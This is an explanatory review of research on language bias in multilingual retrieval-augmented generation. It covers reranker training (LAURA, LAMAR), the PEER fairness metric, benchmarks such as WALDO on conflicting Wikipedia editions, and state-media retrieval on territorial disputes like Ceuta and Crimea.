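| Editions searched | MKQA (12 languages) | XOR-TyDi QA (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 34.2 |
| User's language | 42.1 | 51.5 |
| English | 49.9 | 42.1 |
| User's language and English | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| All 13 | 53.1 | 52.8 |

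English Wikipedia is more useful than the edition in the user's own language on MKQA, whose questions came from English speakers, but less useful on XOR-TyDi QA, whose questions came from speakers of the languages concerned. Which edition has the more useful evidence therefore depends heavily on who asked the questions. Both of the conflicting papers rely on MKQA.

Adding the other 11 editions to those in English and the user's language raised the MKQA score by only one point. The BGE reranker also chose the passages in these runs, so it may have discarded some that would have helped.

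### LAURA: training a reranker on answers

To correct the reranker, Wang and colleagues propose LAURA (Language-Agnostic Utility-driven Reranker Alignment), which retrains it on passages that led to good answers. They build the training data from MKQA questions outside the test set:

1. The retriever fetches 100 passages for a question.
2. The original BGE reranker ranks the passages within each language and keeps up to five, so that every language gets the same number of chances.
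3. Several generators answer from these candidates, and only the languages with the highest average score stay in. If languages tie, all of them stay.
4. Four generators answer the question from each remaining passage on its own. A passage whose average score exceeds 0.8 out of 1 becomes a positive example.
5. Every other passage becomes a negative example.

This produced 17,360 training questions with an average of 6.6 positive passages in 2.9 languages. In training, the reranker scores a short list containing one positive passage and some negatives (one for BGE, seven for Qwen3). The method is called listwise because the loss depends on all the scores in the list:

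$$\mathcal{L}=-s(q,d^{+})+\log\sum_{d\in D}\exp s(q,d)$$

Here $s(q,d)$ is the score of passage $d$ for question $q$, $d^{+}$ is the positive passage and $D$ is the whole list. If the positive passage scores 2 and the only negative scores 3, the loss is 1.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 0.31. Training lowers the loss, which pushes positive passages up the ranking.

The choice of positives can depend on language even though nothing in the loss refers to language. The generators process some languages better than others, so the same fact may score lower in a language they handle poorly. Spelling also affects the score. Chirkova and colleagues give the example of a model's answer, "sofia kovalevskaia", which scores 0.69 against the reference answer "sofya kovalevskaya". If all four generators copied that spelling from a passage, LAURA would reject the passage even though it named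 the right person.

The negatives may introduce a bias against English. On average, 29% of the passages that bge-m3 retrieves for these questions are in English. Of 100 candidates, perhaps 29 would be in English, but at most five of those could become positives. The other English passages would count as negatives even if they contained the answer.

### PEER, a measure of fairness between languages

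Wang and colleagues use PEER (Probability of Equal Expected Rank) to check the retrained rerankers for bias. *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval* (Yang, Jänich and colleagues, 2024) introduced this metric, which is based on the principle that equally relevant documents should have the same expected rank regardless of language.

For one question, suppose there are $N$ relevant passages, with ranks $r_i$ and average rank $\bar r$. Of these, $n_j$ are in language $j$, with average rank $\bar r_j$. The Kruskal–Wallis test, a standard test for differences between groups of ranks, computes

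$$H=(N-1)\,\frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar r_j-\bar r)^2}{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$$

$H$ is large when passages in some languages rank well above those in others. PEER is the test's p-value, the probability of getting an $H$ at least this large if language made no difference. A system's score is the average over all questions, and a higher score means less evidence of unequal treatment. Here are some invented rankings of relevant passages about Ceuta:

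| Ranks of Spanish passages | Ranks of Arabic passages | PEER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 0.009 |
| 1 to 5 and 16 to 20 | 6 to 15 | 1.00 |

The first and third rankings both put every Spanish passage above every Arabic one, but the third scores much lower because ten passages are stronger evidence than four. The last ranking has equal average ranks and a perfect score, but a system that keeps the top five passages would keep only Spanish ones. Yang and colleagues allow for this with an optional cutoff, below which all passages count as tied. Wang and colleagues use the ranks in the full list.

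LAURA raised the BGE reranker's average p-value from 0.594 to 0.663 and the Qwen3 reranker's from 0.661 to 0.672. These changes are hard to interpret because both rerankers were already above the average expected from a reranker that ignored language completely. Such a reranker's p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The test also had fewer than seven positive passages per question, too few to detect a moderate bias reliably.

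PEER can reveal a bias when the evidence is stronger. For English queries over documents in English, French, German and Spanish, Yang and colleagues measured a PEER score of 0.215 for a model trained only on English examples and 0.318 for one trained on translations into the document languages.

### More balance, slightly better answers

LAURA changed the language mix of the BGE reranker's selection a great deal. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each reranker's mix and the estimated ideal mix from the upper bound, where 0 means that they are identical, along with the answer scores:

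| Reranker | Divergence from ideal mix | Score with Llama | Score with Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.203 → 0.090 | 48.9 → 49.9 | 46.7 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.141 → 0.129 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 44.9 → 46.7 |

The BGE reranker's entropy rose to 2.27. If the unit is again natural logarithms, the combined share of English and the query language fell to at most 48%, close to their 45% share of the retrieved passages. But the answers improved by only one point. With the Qwen3 reranker, the language mix hardly changed and the answers improved about twice as much. In each of the four combinations, the gain was between 7% and 13% of the distance to the upper bound.

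The improvement in the answers therefore seems to come from the filter that tests each passage separately, not from better language balance. When Wang and colleagues trained the BGE reranker on the language-balanced selection without this filter, the scores were 48.7 and 46.5, slightly worse than before training. They didn't try the filter without the balancing step, so it is unclear whether balancing helps at all.

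The paper also reports the correlation between the reranker's scores and the quality of the answers. For the BGE reranker, LAURA raised this correlation from about 0.19 to 0.24. Training on the balanced selection alone raised it to 0.27 without improving the answers, so a higher correlation does not guarantee a better system.

Most of the improvement was in European languages. Averaged over both rerankers and both generators, the score for Portuguese rose from 63.1 to 65.9. Japanese and Chinese rose by half a point, which could be chance, and Korean fell slightly. The spelling of names may be part of the reason. Chirkova and colleagues manually checked 50 answers per language and found 11 in Russian and 8 in Chinese that were correct but had names in English or in a different transliteration. They found none in French.

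### LAMAR: putting the user's language first

In *LAMAR*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker with nearly the opposite aim. It is meant to put the passage in the query language first when passages in several languages are equally relevant. In their tests with two larger generators, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answers tended to be better when the passage was in the question's language, as Jang and colleagues had found with a smaller model.

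Training has two stages. In the first, an existing reranker scores a question and passage in English, and LAMAR learns to give the same score to translations of that pair. In the second, it scores four passages at a time: a relevant and an irrelevant one, each in the query language and in another language. One part of the loss puts relevant passages above irrelevant ones, and a second part favours the query language:

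$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\,s^{+}_{\text{other}}-s^{+}_{\text{same}}}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{\,s^{-}_{\text{other}}-s^{-}_{\text{same}}}\right)\right]$$

This part shrinks as the version in the query language moves further ahead of its translation. The intended order puts both relevant passages (marked with a plus sign) before the irrelevant ones (marked with a minus sign), and puts the query language first within each pair, so language should never outweigh relevance.

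Hong and colleagues tested LAMAR and 13 other rerankers on exact translations of the same passages and recorded how often each put the query-language version first:

| Reranker | XQuAD (12 versions) | Belebele (14 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMAR | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| BGE-Reranker-V2-M3 | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | 33.0% | 43.3% |
| Random choice | 8.3% | 7.1% |

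The two rerankers that Wang and colleagues studied favour the query language when relevance is equal, which supports half of their diagnosis. The evidence for a preference for English is weaker. For English questions, jina-reranker-v3 ranked the English version first only 27.2% of the time, whereas for Thai questions it ranked the Thai version first 97.7% of the time. Qwen3-Reranker-4B ranked the English version first for 20.9% of English questions, well below its average. Wang and colleagues did not study either of these models, but the results suggest that a large share of English evidence can come from the candidates available to the reranker.

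LAMAR's preference for the query language doesn't seem to make it worse at judging relevance. It averaged 86.8 on five general reranking benchmarks, compared with 86.3 for the BGE reranker. These comparisons only measure ranking, so they don't show whether LAMAR leads to better answers than LAURA.

A system could combine the two approaches, choosing content as LAURA does and then the most readable version as LAMAR does, but it is difficult to recognise when two passages are versions of the same content. LAMAR learned from translations, so when it ranks separate accounts of similar relevance, such as the Spanish and Arabic articles on Ceuta, its language preference may determine which one the user gets.

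### Questions without an agreed answer

LAURA is unsuitable for disputed questions because its training depends on a reference answer. If the reference answer for Ceuta is "Spain", a passage that leads generators to answer "Spain" can become a positive example, and one that leads them to answer "Morocco" becomes a negative. The retrained reranker could then score well on language balance by selecting equal numbers of Spanish, Arabic and English passages, even if all of them supported Spain's claim.

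Accepting either country as correct would not solve this problem. Passages arguing for either side could then get full marks, so nothing in the training would discourage selecting five passages that all take the same side. If the correct answer had to report both claims, an overview of the dispute would pass. But because LAURA tests passages one at a time, a detailed account of Morocco's case would fail, even if the other four passages lacked that information.

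Similarly, the reference answer to MKQA's question about the president during the Korean War names the American presidents, so LAURA would treat a Korean passage about Syngman Rhee as a negative example.

PEER is easier to adapt because it needs only a judgement of relevance. Yang and colleagues mention an analyst who could reach biased conclusions if relevant documents in one language were missing, because each language covers different aspects of the subject. For Ceuta, annotators could mark every passage that discusses sovereignty as relevant, whichever country it supports, and PEER with a cutoff at five would then show whether the reranker favours Spanish or Arabic passages. The BordIRLines study found that labels for which side a passage supports are much less reliable than relevance labels, so a test of balance between viewpoints would be considerably harder to build.

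## What models answer when two language editions contradict each other

Even if the retriever and reranker work well, the generator may receive a Korean article and an English one that disagree. To find out which one its answer matches, researchers supply the documents themselves, keep them fixed and change only the language of the question. If the answers differ systematically, the language of the question must be the cause.

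### An invented festival and an invented war

In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) created documents about an invented festival and an invented war, so that no model could answer from memory. The two accounts of the festival share some facts and contradict each other on others, and each has facts the other lacks. The two accounts of the war each take one side. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo and Google Translate to turn this material into 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic.

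Sharma and colleagues gave each model both versions in every combination of the five languages and asked 43 questions in all five, for 5,375 answers per model. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Aya 23. To see where an answer came from, the researchers compared it with reference answers based on one version alone. On average, 42.0% of answers followed the document in the question's language, 29.6% followed the other document, 8.6% combined the two, and 19.8% matched neither.

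The preference depends heavily on the kind of question:

| Question | Followed the document in the question's language | Followed the other document |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, asking for a summary | 57.1% | 25.4% |
| About a fact on which the versions conflict | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| About a fact that only one version has | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| Asking the model to choose between two conflicting facts | 28.7% | 27.6% |
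| Neutral question about the war | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Leading question about the war | 43.5% | 36.3% |

When only one version had the fact, language made almost no difference. When the versions conflicted, models followed the document in the question's language about three times as often as the other. They did so about twice as often on broad questions. This matters when one edition leaves something out because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, people can't ask for a fact they don't know is missing. If a Dutch reader had asked in 2010 whether anyone accused the Dutch of complicity at Srebrenica, a model with both articles might well have found the answer in the English one. A reader who only asked what happened there would probably have got the Dutch article's account.

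When neither document was in the question's language, models drew on English documents most often (49.3%) and Arabic ones least often (39.8%). Moonshot, a model developed for Chinese, used English documents slightly more than Chinese ones even for questions in Chinese.

The scoring is rough because the researchers machine-translated every answer back into English, then scored the longer ones by similarity to the references, using thresholds they set by hand. The contrast between missing and conflicting facts is more reliable because they scored both by keywords.

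### Which documents models cite

In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested whether language alone affects which document a model cites, using language versions that did not contradict each other. They took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with a few English documents that answer it, and used Google to translate the documents into eight languages. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, citing one document per sentence. The researchers then used other models to check the citations and kept 792 sentences.

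In the test, a model receives the question, the documents and one of these sentences, followed by an opening bracket. It has to fill in the number of the document that supports the sentence. Only that document's language varies, and everything else stays in English.

All six models found the right document most often when it was in English, with accuracy between 60.0% and 86.2%. On average, accuracy was 8 points lower when the document was in Spanish, 18 points lower in Bengali and 24 points lower in Swahili. The average drop over all eight languages was about 13 points. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the Bengali translations scored better on quality than the Arabic ones but caused a larger drop.

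When the question was in one of the other eight languages, the preference reversed but was much weaker. With the remaining documents in English, models found the right one about 3 points more often when it was in the question's language than when it was in English. The difference favored the question's language in 38 of the 48 combinations of model and language. If the advantages of matching the question's language and of being in English are additive, the published figures imply about 8 points for the match and 5 for English.

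Ki and colleagues also report that models sometimes favor a passage for its language over a more relevant one. They gave each model one passage that answered the question and one on a similar topic that didn't. Gemma 3 27B cited the right passage 94.4% of the time when both were in English. This fell to 86.2% when the right passage was in Spanish and the other in English, so the model still cited the relevant passage in most cases. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better when the right passage was in Korean, Russian or Swahili.

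In the main test every version of a document has the same content, so a reader loses little whichever language the model prefers.

### Real articles with a planted contradiction

*Where's Waldo?*, a study Ki also led, during an internship at Microsoft, introduced the WALDO benchmark in October 2026. WALDO tests the same preference on Wikipedia articles that differ between languages. The researchers started with edits made since 2020 to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions. They kept an edit only if it added a fact that is still in the article and is missing from the English article on the same subject. About 0.3% of the edits, some 4,800, met these criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra used them to write questions and answers in English and the language of the edited article, and 11,888 pairs remained after further checks.

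Each pair of articles is used in two tests. In the first, the model receives the original articles, and the English one lacks the fact (a knowledge gap). For the second, GPT-5.6 Terra adds a different version of the fact to the English article, which creates a knowledge conflict. For example, the Korean article on the German economy gives East German productivity and income as 85% of the West German level, while the altered English article gives 72%.

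Each model gets only questions that concern events after its training data ends and that it answered wrongly in both languages when given no documents. This left 3,551 questions for Llama 3.1 and 968 for GPT-5.5. The filter largely removes conflicts between the articles and the model's memory, which are the subject of *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026).

Agreement is the percentage of answers that match the original fact, the one in the non-English article. The main measure compares agreement when the question is in that article's language ($Q_{\text{src}}$) with agreement when it is in English ($Q_{\text{en}}$):

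$$\Delta_{\text{agree}}=\text{Agreement}(Q_{\text{src}})-\text{Agreement}(Q_{\text{en}})$$

If a model gives the Korean article's figure for 90% of questions in Korean and 20% of the same questions in English, the gap is 70 points. When the articles conflict, a model that always gave the figure from the article in the question's language would have a gap of 100 points. A model whose answers didn't depend on the question's language would have a gap of zero, even if it always gave the English article's figure. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that a model treats the two accounts fairly.

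### Missing facts and conflicting facts

The table averages the published results over the five languages:

| Model | Gap when English lacks the fact | Conflict: agreement, asked in the other language | Conflict: agreement, asked in English | Gap under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 82.4 | 13.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1 | 68.8 | 16.0 | 52.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 18.2 | 63.3 | 11.0 | 52.3 |
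| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 69.5 | 18.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5 | 80.0 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0 | 75.6 | 27.3 | 48.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.3 | 81.7 | 29.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 | 89.5 | 21.2 | 68.3 |

When the English article lacked the fact, the five models the paper classes as closed found it in the other article almost regardless of the question's language. For the three small open models, the question's language made a difference of 12 to 18 points. When the articles conflicted, it made a large difference for every model, averaging 55.7 points.

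GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, had the smallest gap on missing facts but nearly the largest on conflicting ones. Better reading evidently doesn't remove the preference. It may even widen the measured gap, because a model that reliably finds the answer in either article makes fewer unrelated errors, so more of its answers match one of the two accounts.

If a good model has both articles and the question asks directly for a fact, an omission in one edition does little harm. The greater risk then is that the retriever or reranker drops the other article. But WALDO's questions all ask for a specific fact, so they can't test what a model leaves out of a summary. The results for broad questions in *Faux Polyglot* are less encouraging.

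### Swapped facts, matching facts and extra documents

In the main test, the false fact is always planted in the English article. To check whether this placement explains the result, the researchers swapped the two facts, putting the true one in the English article. Agreement with the true fact was then 53.5 points higher on average for English questions. The preference is therefore about equally strong in both directions.

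When both articles contained the true fact, the gap was within about two points of zero for seven of the eight models, so the large gaps under conflict don't come from trouble understanding the question in one of the languages. The exception was Aya Expanse, which did 12.4 points better on English questions.

The models' citations changed in the same way as their answers. When the articles conflicted, GPT-5.5 cited the non-English one for 89.9% of questions asked in that article's language and for 19.7% of the same questions asked in English.

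Adding four web documents did little to weaken the preference. The gap under conflict still averaged 52.5 points and was 68.1 for GPT-5.5. Because the planted facts are false, some of the web documents may have supported the true ones, but models still gave the true fact for only 7% to 26% of English questions.

This is a limited test of retrieval, though, because the researchers always supplied both Wikipedia articles. A retriever that favours the question's language might have returned only one, leaving the model with no conflict to resolve.

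### How strong the preference is

WALDO's prompt asks for a single-sentence answer that cites the most relevant document. The model has no memory of the fact and usually no good basis for choosing between the articles, so even a slight preference for the question's language could decide most cases, just as a bonus of 0.05 decided which passages about Ceuta reached the generator in the first example. The gap measures how often language decides between the articles, but not how much evidence would outweigh the language preference. Giving one article a better source or a more recent date could test that.

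The researchers looked for other explanations, including the length and order of the articles and whether the topic was local, but none reliably predicted the preference.

The format also doesn't show whether the model detected the conflict. In *X-MADAM-RAG*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B short Chinese and English texts that contradicted each other and asked it for both an answer and a conflict flag. The model flagged the conflict in 74% of cases, and in 62% of cases in a smaller set with more natural wording. Even a small model can therefore often detect a conflict when the prompt asks about it.

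### Switching off attention heads

The WALDO researchers tried two remedies on only the three open models, because both require access to a model's internals. The first targets attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

The method, called QPHA, looks for heads that shift towards the matching article when the question changes language. It estimates how much each head contributes to the likelihood of an answer by multiplying the head's output by the gradient, which measures how a small change in that output would affect the likelihood. Write $\text{Attr}(A,\ell)$ for the contribution to answer $A$ when the question is in language $\ell$, $A_{\text{src}}$ for the original answer and $A'_{\text{en}}$ for the planted one. The head's score is

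$$\big[\text{Attr}(A_{\text{src}},\text{src})-\text{Attr}(A'_{\text{en}},\text{src})\big]-\big[\text{Attr}(A_{\text{src}},\text{en})-\text{Attr}(A'_{\text{en}},\text{en})\big]$$

Suppose that for a Korean question, a head contributes 0.3 to the Korean article's answer and 0.1 to the planted English one. For the English question, it contributes 0.1 to the Korean answer and 0.4 to the English one. Its score is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. A head that contributed more to the Korean answer by the same amount for both questions would score zero, because the difference doesn't depend on the question.

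The researchers switched off the eight highest-scoring heads, either by setting their output to zero or by replacing it with its average. Both methods reduced the agreement gap, which was roughly 60 points, by 4.8 points on average. Switching off eight random heads reduced it by 1.3 or 2.1 points, about three points less. The preference is probably spread over many parts of the model, or other parts compensate when these heads are off.

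The change had a larger effect on a second measure, the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to the original answer in the two question languages. For Llama, this gap fell from 29.9 to 9.1 points. But the measure uses the answer as written in the non-English language. After the change, Llama gave that text a much higher probability when asked in English (38.2%, up from 17.7%), while its agreement rose only from 15.7% to 22.4%. Some of these heads may therefore affect which language the model replies in, as well as which article it relies on. The test with the true fact in both articles also suggests this, because Llama still had a probability gap of 8.3 points when both articles contained the same fact.

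The heads are at least in a plausible location. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki and colleagues traced how the same Llama model chooses a document to cite, and found that the choice appears around layers 18 to 22 and rarely changes afterwards. Seven of the eight heads that QPHA selected are in layers 8 to 16, early enough to influence that choice. Both methods are indirect, so this is only weak evidence that they do.

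### Training the model to give the original fact

The second remedy, QLoRA, compresses the model and trains a small set of added weights while the rest stay fixed. The researchers used about a tenth of the data for training and tried two objectives. The first, "promote", makes the original answer more likely when the question is in English:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{promote}}=-S_{\text{en}}(A_{\text{en}})$$

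Here $S_\ell(A)$ is the average log-likelihood per token of answer $A$ for a question in language $\ell$, and $A_{\text{en}}$ is the original fact in English. The second objective, "contrastive", also makes the planted answer less likely and maintains the original answer for questions in the other language:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}=S_{\text{en}}(A'_{\text{en}})-S_{\text{src}}(A_{\text{src}})-\lambda\,S_{\text{en}}(A_{\text{en}})$$

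The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the "promote" term counts. Training worked far better than switching off heads. The starting gaps differ from those in the earlier table because the researchers selected questions differently for this part.

| Model | Agreement gap before | Eight heads set to zero | Promote | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 56.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
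| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8 | 55.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

According to the abstract, training reduces the gap "by up to 61.5%". This figure matches the drop in Llama's gap from 63.0 to 1.5, which is 61.5 percentage points, or about 98% of the original gap, so the abstract understates the reduction.

But the gap closed because the models learned to give the same account regardless of the question's language. With the "promote" objective, Llama's agreement with the non-English article rose from 15.7% to 87.0% for English questions and from 78.7% to 89.3% for questions in the other language. The correct answer in these training examples is always in the non-English article, so a model could answer all of them correctly by learning to ignore the English article whenever the two disagree. If it applied that rule to Ceuta, it would give the Spanish or the Arabic article's account, depending on which one accompanied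 the English article, to people asking in any language.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the facts swapped, and the remaining gaps were again below five points. This time the models mostly gave the fact in the English article, in both languages. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers trained new models on swapped examples. If they did, the models could have learned the opposite rule. If they reused the earlier models, those models must have detected the planted facts in some other way, perhaps because those facts fit badly with the rest of the article. That ability would be useful against vandalism but not in a real dispute, where editors on both sides believe what they wrote.

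Neither objective rewards an answer that reports both accounts. The contrastive objective even penalises the model for giving the planted answer a high probability, which could discourage it from mentioning that answer at all. The training suits cases where someone already knows which article is right, but the paper's introduction argues that a system should reveal a conflict it cannot resolve.

### Planted errors and real disputes

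WALDO's conflicts concern details. About 21% involve numbers, 18% dates, 12% people, 10% organisations and 8% places, and the rest involve other details, such as occupations and species. One changes the television station that broadcast an interview with a Japanese businessman. The benchmark wasn't designed to test political disagreements, and GPT-5.6 Terra was instructed to keep each planted sentence neutral in tone.

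Real disagreements between editions are often less clear-cut. The Dutch and English articles on Srebrenica differed mostly in framing and omissions, most of which a question with a one-word answer would have missed. Palta and colleagues also found few outright factual conflicts in their hand-checked sample. The 55.7-point gap may therefore apply to a fairly rare situation, though it is probably more common in articles on wars and borders where editors rely on different national sources.

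Models may also handle political subjects more cautiously. Sharma and colleagues chose invented subjects partly because real controversies can trigger a model's safety measures, which are stronger in languages such as English. A model that readily picks one of two television stations might qualify its answer or refuse to give one when asked about Crimea.

Every WALDO question also pairs English with one other language, so none covers the choice between Spanish and Arabic articles that a system may face when answering questions about Ceuta.

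### Why answers on territorial disputes were more consistent

The WALDO result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that pooled retrieval made answers on territorial disputes more consistent. Both studies tested GPT-4o. Its gap of 50.7 points in WALDO means that its answers in the two languages could have agreed on at most 49% of the questions. In Li and colleagues' study, its consistency on territorial disputes was 85.2 with pooled passages.

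Li and colleagues compared pooled passages with passages from the asker's own edition. If each edition supports its own side, separate evidence can lead to completely opposed answers, and a shared pool can reduce the disagreement even if the model still favours passages in the question's language. WALDO shows how much disagreement can remain when all askers get the same evidence, but it does not compare this with separate evidence.

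Few of the passages on territorial disputes discussed ownership, and many of those took no side, so the pool often contained no contradiction, whereas every conflict question in WALDO has exactly one contradiction, on the point the question asks about. Models also have some prior knowledge of most disputed territories. GPT-4o's answers were already fairly consistent without any passages, whereas WALDO excludes any question a model can answer from memory.

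The wording of the questions may also matter. "Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" includes both possible answers. In *Faux Polyglot*, the preference for the question's language nearly disappeared when the question required a choice between two conflicting facts. *Faux Polyglot* had only three such questions, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that multiple-choice questions understate the effect on people who ask an open question, such as which country Ceuta belongs to.

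An experiment could test this directly by giving a model one Spanish passage that argues for Spain and one Arabic passage that argues for Morocco, then asking the open question in both languages. If the WALDO result also holds for political questions, the model will usually answer Spain in Spanish and Morocco in Arabic. The experiment could use the passages that Li and colleagues collected, but someone would first have to pick out the opposing pairs by hand because the viewpoint labels are unreliable.

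## Retrieval from state media and the open web

Wikipedia's neutrality policy limits how much its language editions can differ, but state media have no such common policy. Russian outlets have reported in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets have reported in English that Russia annexed it. A chatbot that searches the web can retrieve either account. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) repeat their test on territorial disputes, using state media instead of Wikipedia.

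### 118 million articles from state media

The researchers first built WorldStateMedia, a collection of articles released in October 2026. They drew it from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large sets of web pages that developers use to train language models. They took the list of outlets from State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database*, which covers public broadcasters as well as government mouthpieces. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate candidate web addresses for the outlets, checked the addresses by hand, and then used a program to extract every page from those sites. The collection contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, dating from 2013 to 2025, or 58 million without the repeat copies saved by later crawls.

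State Media Monitor assigns each outlet to one of seven levels according to its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues merge these levels into two labels. "Controlled" covers outlets whose editorial line the state controls, including formally public or private ones that it has captured, and "independent" covers broadcasters such as the BBC. The labels describe who has power over an outlet, not how accurate its articles are.

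The labels can also change from year to year. In 2025 the American agency that runs Voice of America moved from independent to controlled, so 58% of the American pages in English now count as controlled. The collection uses the 2025 labels throughout, under which most of Spain's pages also count as controlled. State Media Monitor has since moved the Spanish broadcaster RTVE to the independent group.

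Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise has little to do with propaganda output. From 2024 many independent publishers blocked web crawlers, so their pages fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets fell much less. State media as a whole make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, but the share is much higher in some smaller languages:

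| Language | State media's share of all web pages | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Spanish | 0.5% | 82.4% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share doesn't always mean the local government dominates. Nigeria's state outlets contributed only 323 pages in languages other than English, so most of the roughly 40,000 Hausa pages presumably come from foreign broadcasters such as the BBC.

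The figures also count only pages on the outlets' own sites, although other sites copy state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared about 190 million Chinese web pages from another training collection with some 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It counted a match when long sequences of words overlapped. 1.64% of the pages matched, and only 12% of those were on known government or news sites. Blocking those sites would therefore leave most of the copied text in place.

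The matches were also concentrated in political material. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. The average share of state media in a language therefore probably understates the share that a search about politics might return.

### State media on territorial disputes

The retrieval experiment uses the same questions about disputed territories as before, and the same scores for factuality, consistency and bias. An OpenAI embedding model finds the state media articles closest to each question. Li and colleagues vary both the language of the articles and the countries they come from, which gives four settings. For a question about Ceuta in Spanish, they are:

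| | Single-country | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| English-language articles | Spain's state media in English | Spain's and Morocco's state media in English |
| Domestic-language articles | Spain's state media in Spanish | Spain's and Morocco's state media in their own languages |

The researchers treat English articles as written for foreigners, except those from English-speaking countries, which also count as domestic. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with those from retrieving Wikipedia articles and from using no retrieval.

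English-language articles from a single country produced the most divergent answers. Command-R and Llama had bias scores above 100, meaning they named the controlling country more than twice as often in that country's language as in its rivals' languages. With single-language retrieval from Wikipedia, Command-R scored 12.9 and a closely related Llama model scored 24.5.

Surprisingly, a country's English articles divide the answers more than its articles in the language of the question. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles may be more partisan, or that models may adopt a slant more readily from English text. Relevance could also play a part, since a search of English articles may find more text about who owns a territory. When the researchers compared Russian and Ukrainian outlets, the topics most typical of domestic-language articles included the Bank of Russia and Ukraine's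 postal service, while Russia's English articles covered foreign affairs broadly. Translating the English articles into the language of the question would show how much of the effect is due to English itself.

Pooling the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent and less biased than single-country retrieval, for all four models and with both kinds of state media. However, it also gave the lowest factuality, with the largest drops for articles in domestic languages. Across all the combinations of model and setting, factuality changed as follows compared with no retrieval:

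| Source | Combinations tested | Factuality rose | Little change | Factuality fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

### Reading the drop in factuality

This comparison favours Wikipedia, since its own list supplies the correct answers. According to Li and colleagues, Russian outlets stress control on the ground, while Ukrainian ones stress internationally recognised borders. A model's factuality score also falls if it reads an article that stresses those borders and names a territory's legal owner instead of the country that holds it.

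The drop under pooling may have another cause, since the factuality score depends only on the English questions. In the single-country settings, each question gets articles from the country associated with its language. But in most disputes no claimant's language is English, and the paper doesn't specify which outlets supply the articles for the English question in those cases. If they are British or American, the English question gets articles from the claimants' own media only when the sources are pooled. The lower score would then reflect the switch to partisan sources, and combining them might itself do no harm.

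A pool can also be very uneven. These are the numbers of pages in WorldStateMedia from the state media of some rival claimants, including repeats:

| Territory | Claimant | English pages | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceuta | Spain | 122,000 | 1,180,000 |
| Ceuta | Morocco | 952 | 42,800 |
| Crimea | Russia | 8,260,000 | 6,220,000 |
| Crimea | Ukraine | 160,000 | 335,000 |
| Falkland Islands | United Kingdom | 6,350,000 | 81,300 |
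| Falkland Islands | Argentina | 124 | 27,800 |
| Golan Heights | Israel | 12 | 10,000 |
| Golan Heights | Syria | 64,100 | 178,000 |

India is missing because its state media are mainly radio and television, so a pooled search on Kashmir could find Pakistani articles but no Indian ones. Few of Morocco's 952 English pages can be about Ceuta, so a pooled English search on Ceuta would probably return mainly English articles from Spain, whatever the language of the question. The answers could then be consistent across languages but one-sided.

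Language models were used to extract separate facts from the articles on Crimea. In the English articles, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts on most topics. The two sides were closer in the domestic-language articles, where Ukrainian outlets supplied 48% of the facts on the 2018 naval clash in the Kerch Strait. Russian outlets report that Ukrainian ships crossed Russia's border illegally, while Ukrainian outlets report that Russian forces fired on the ships and seized them.

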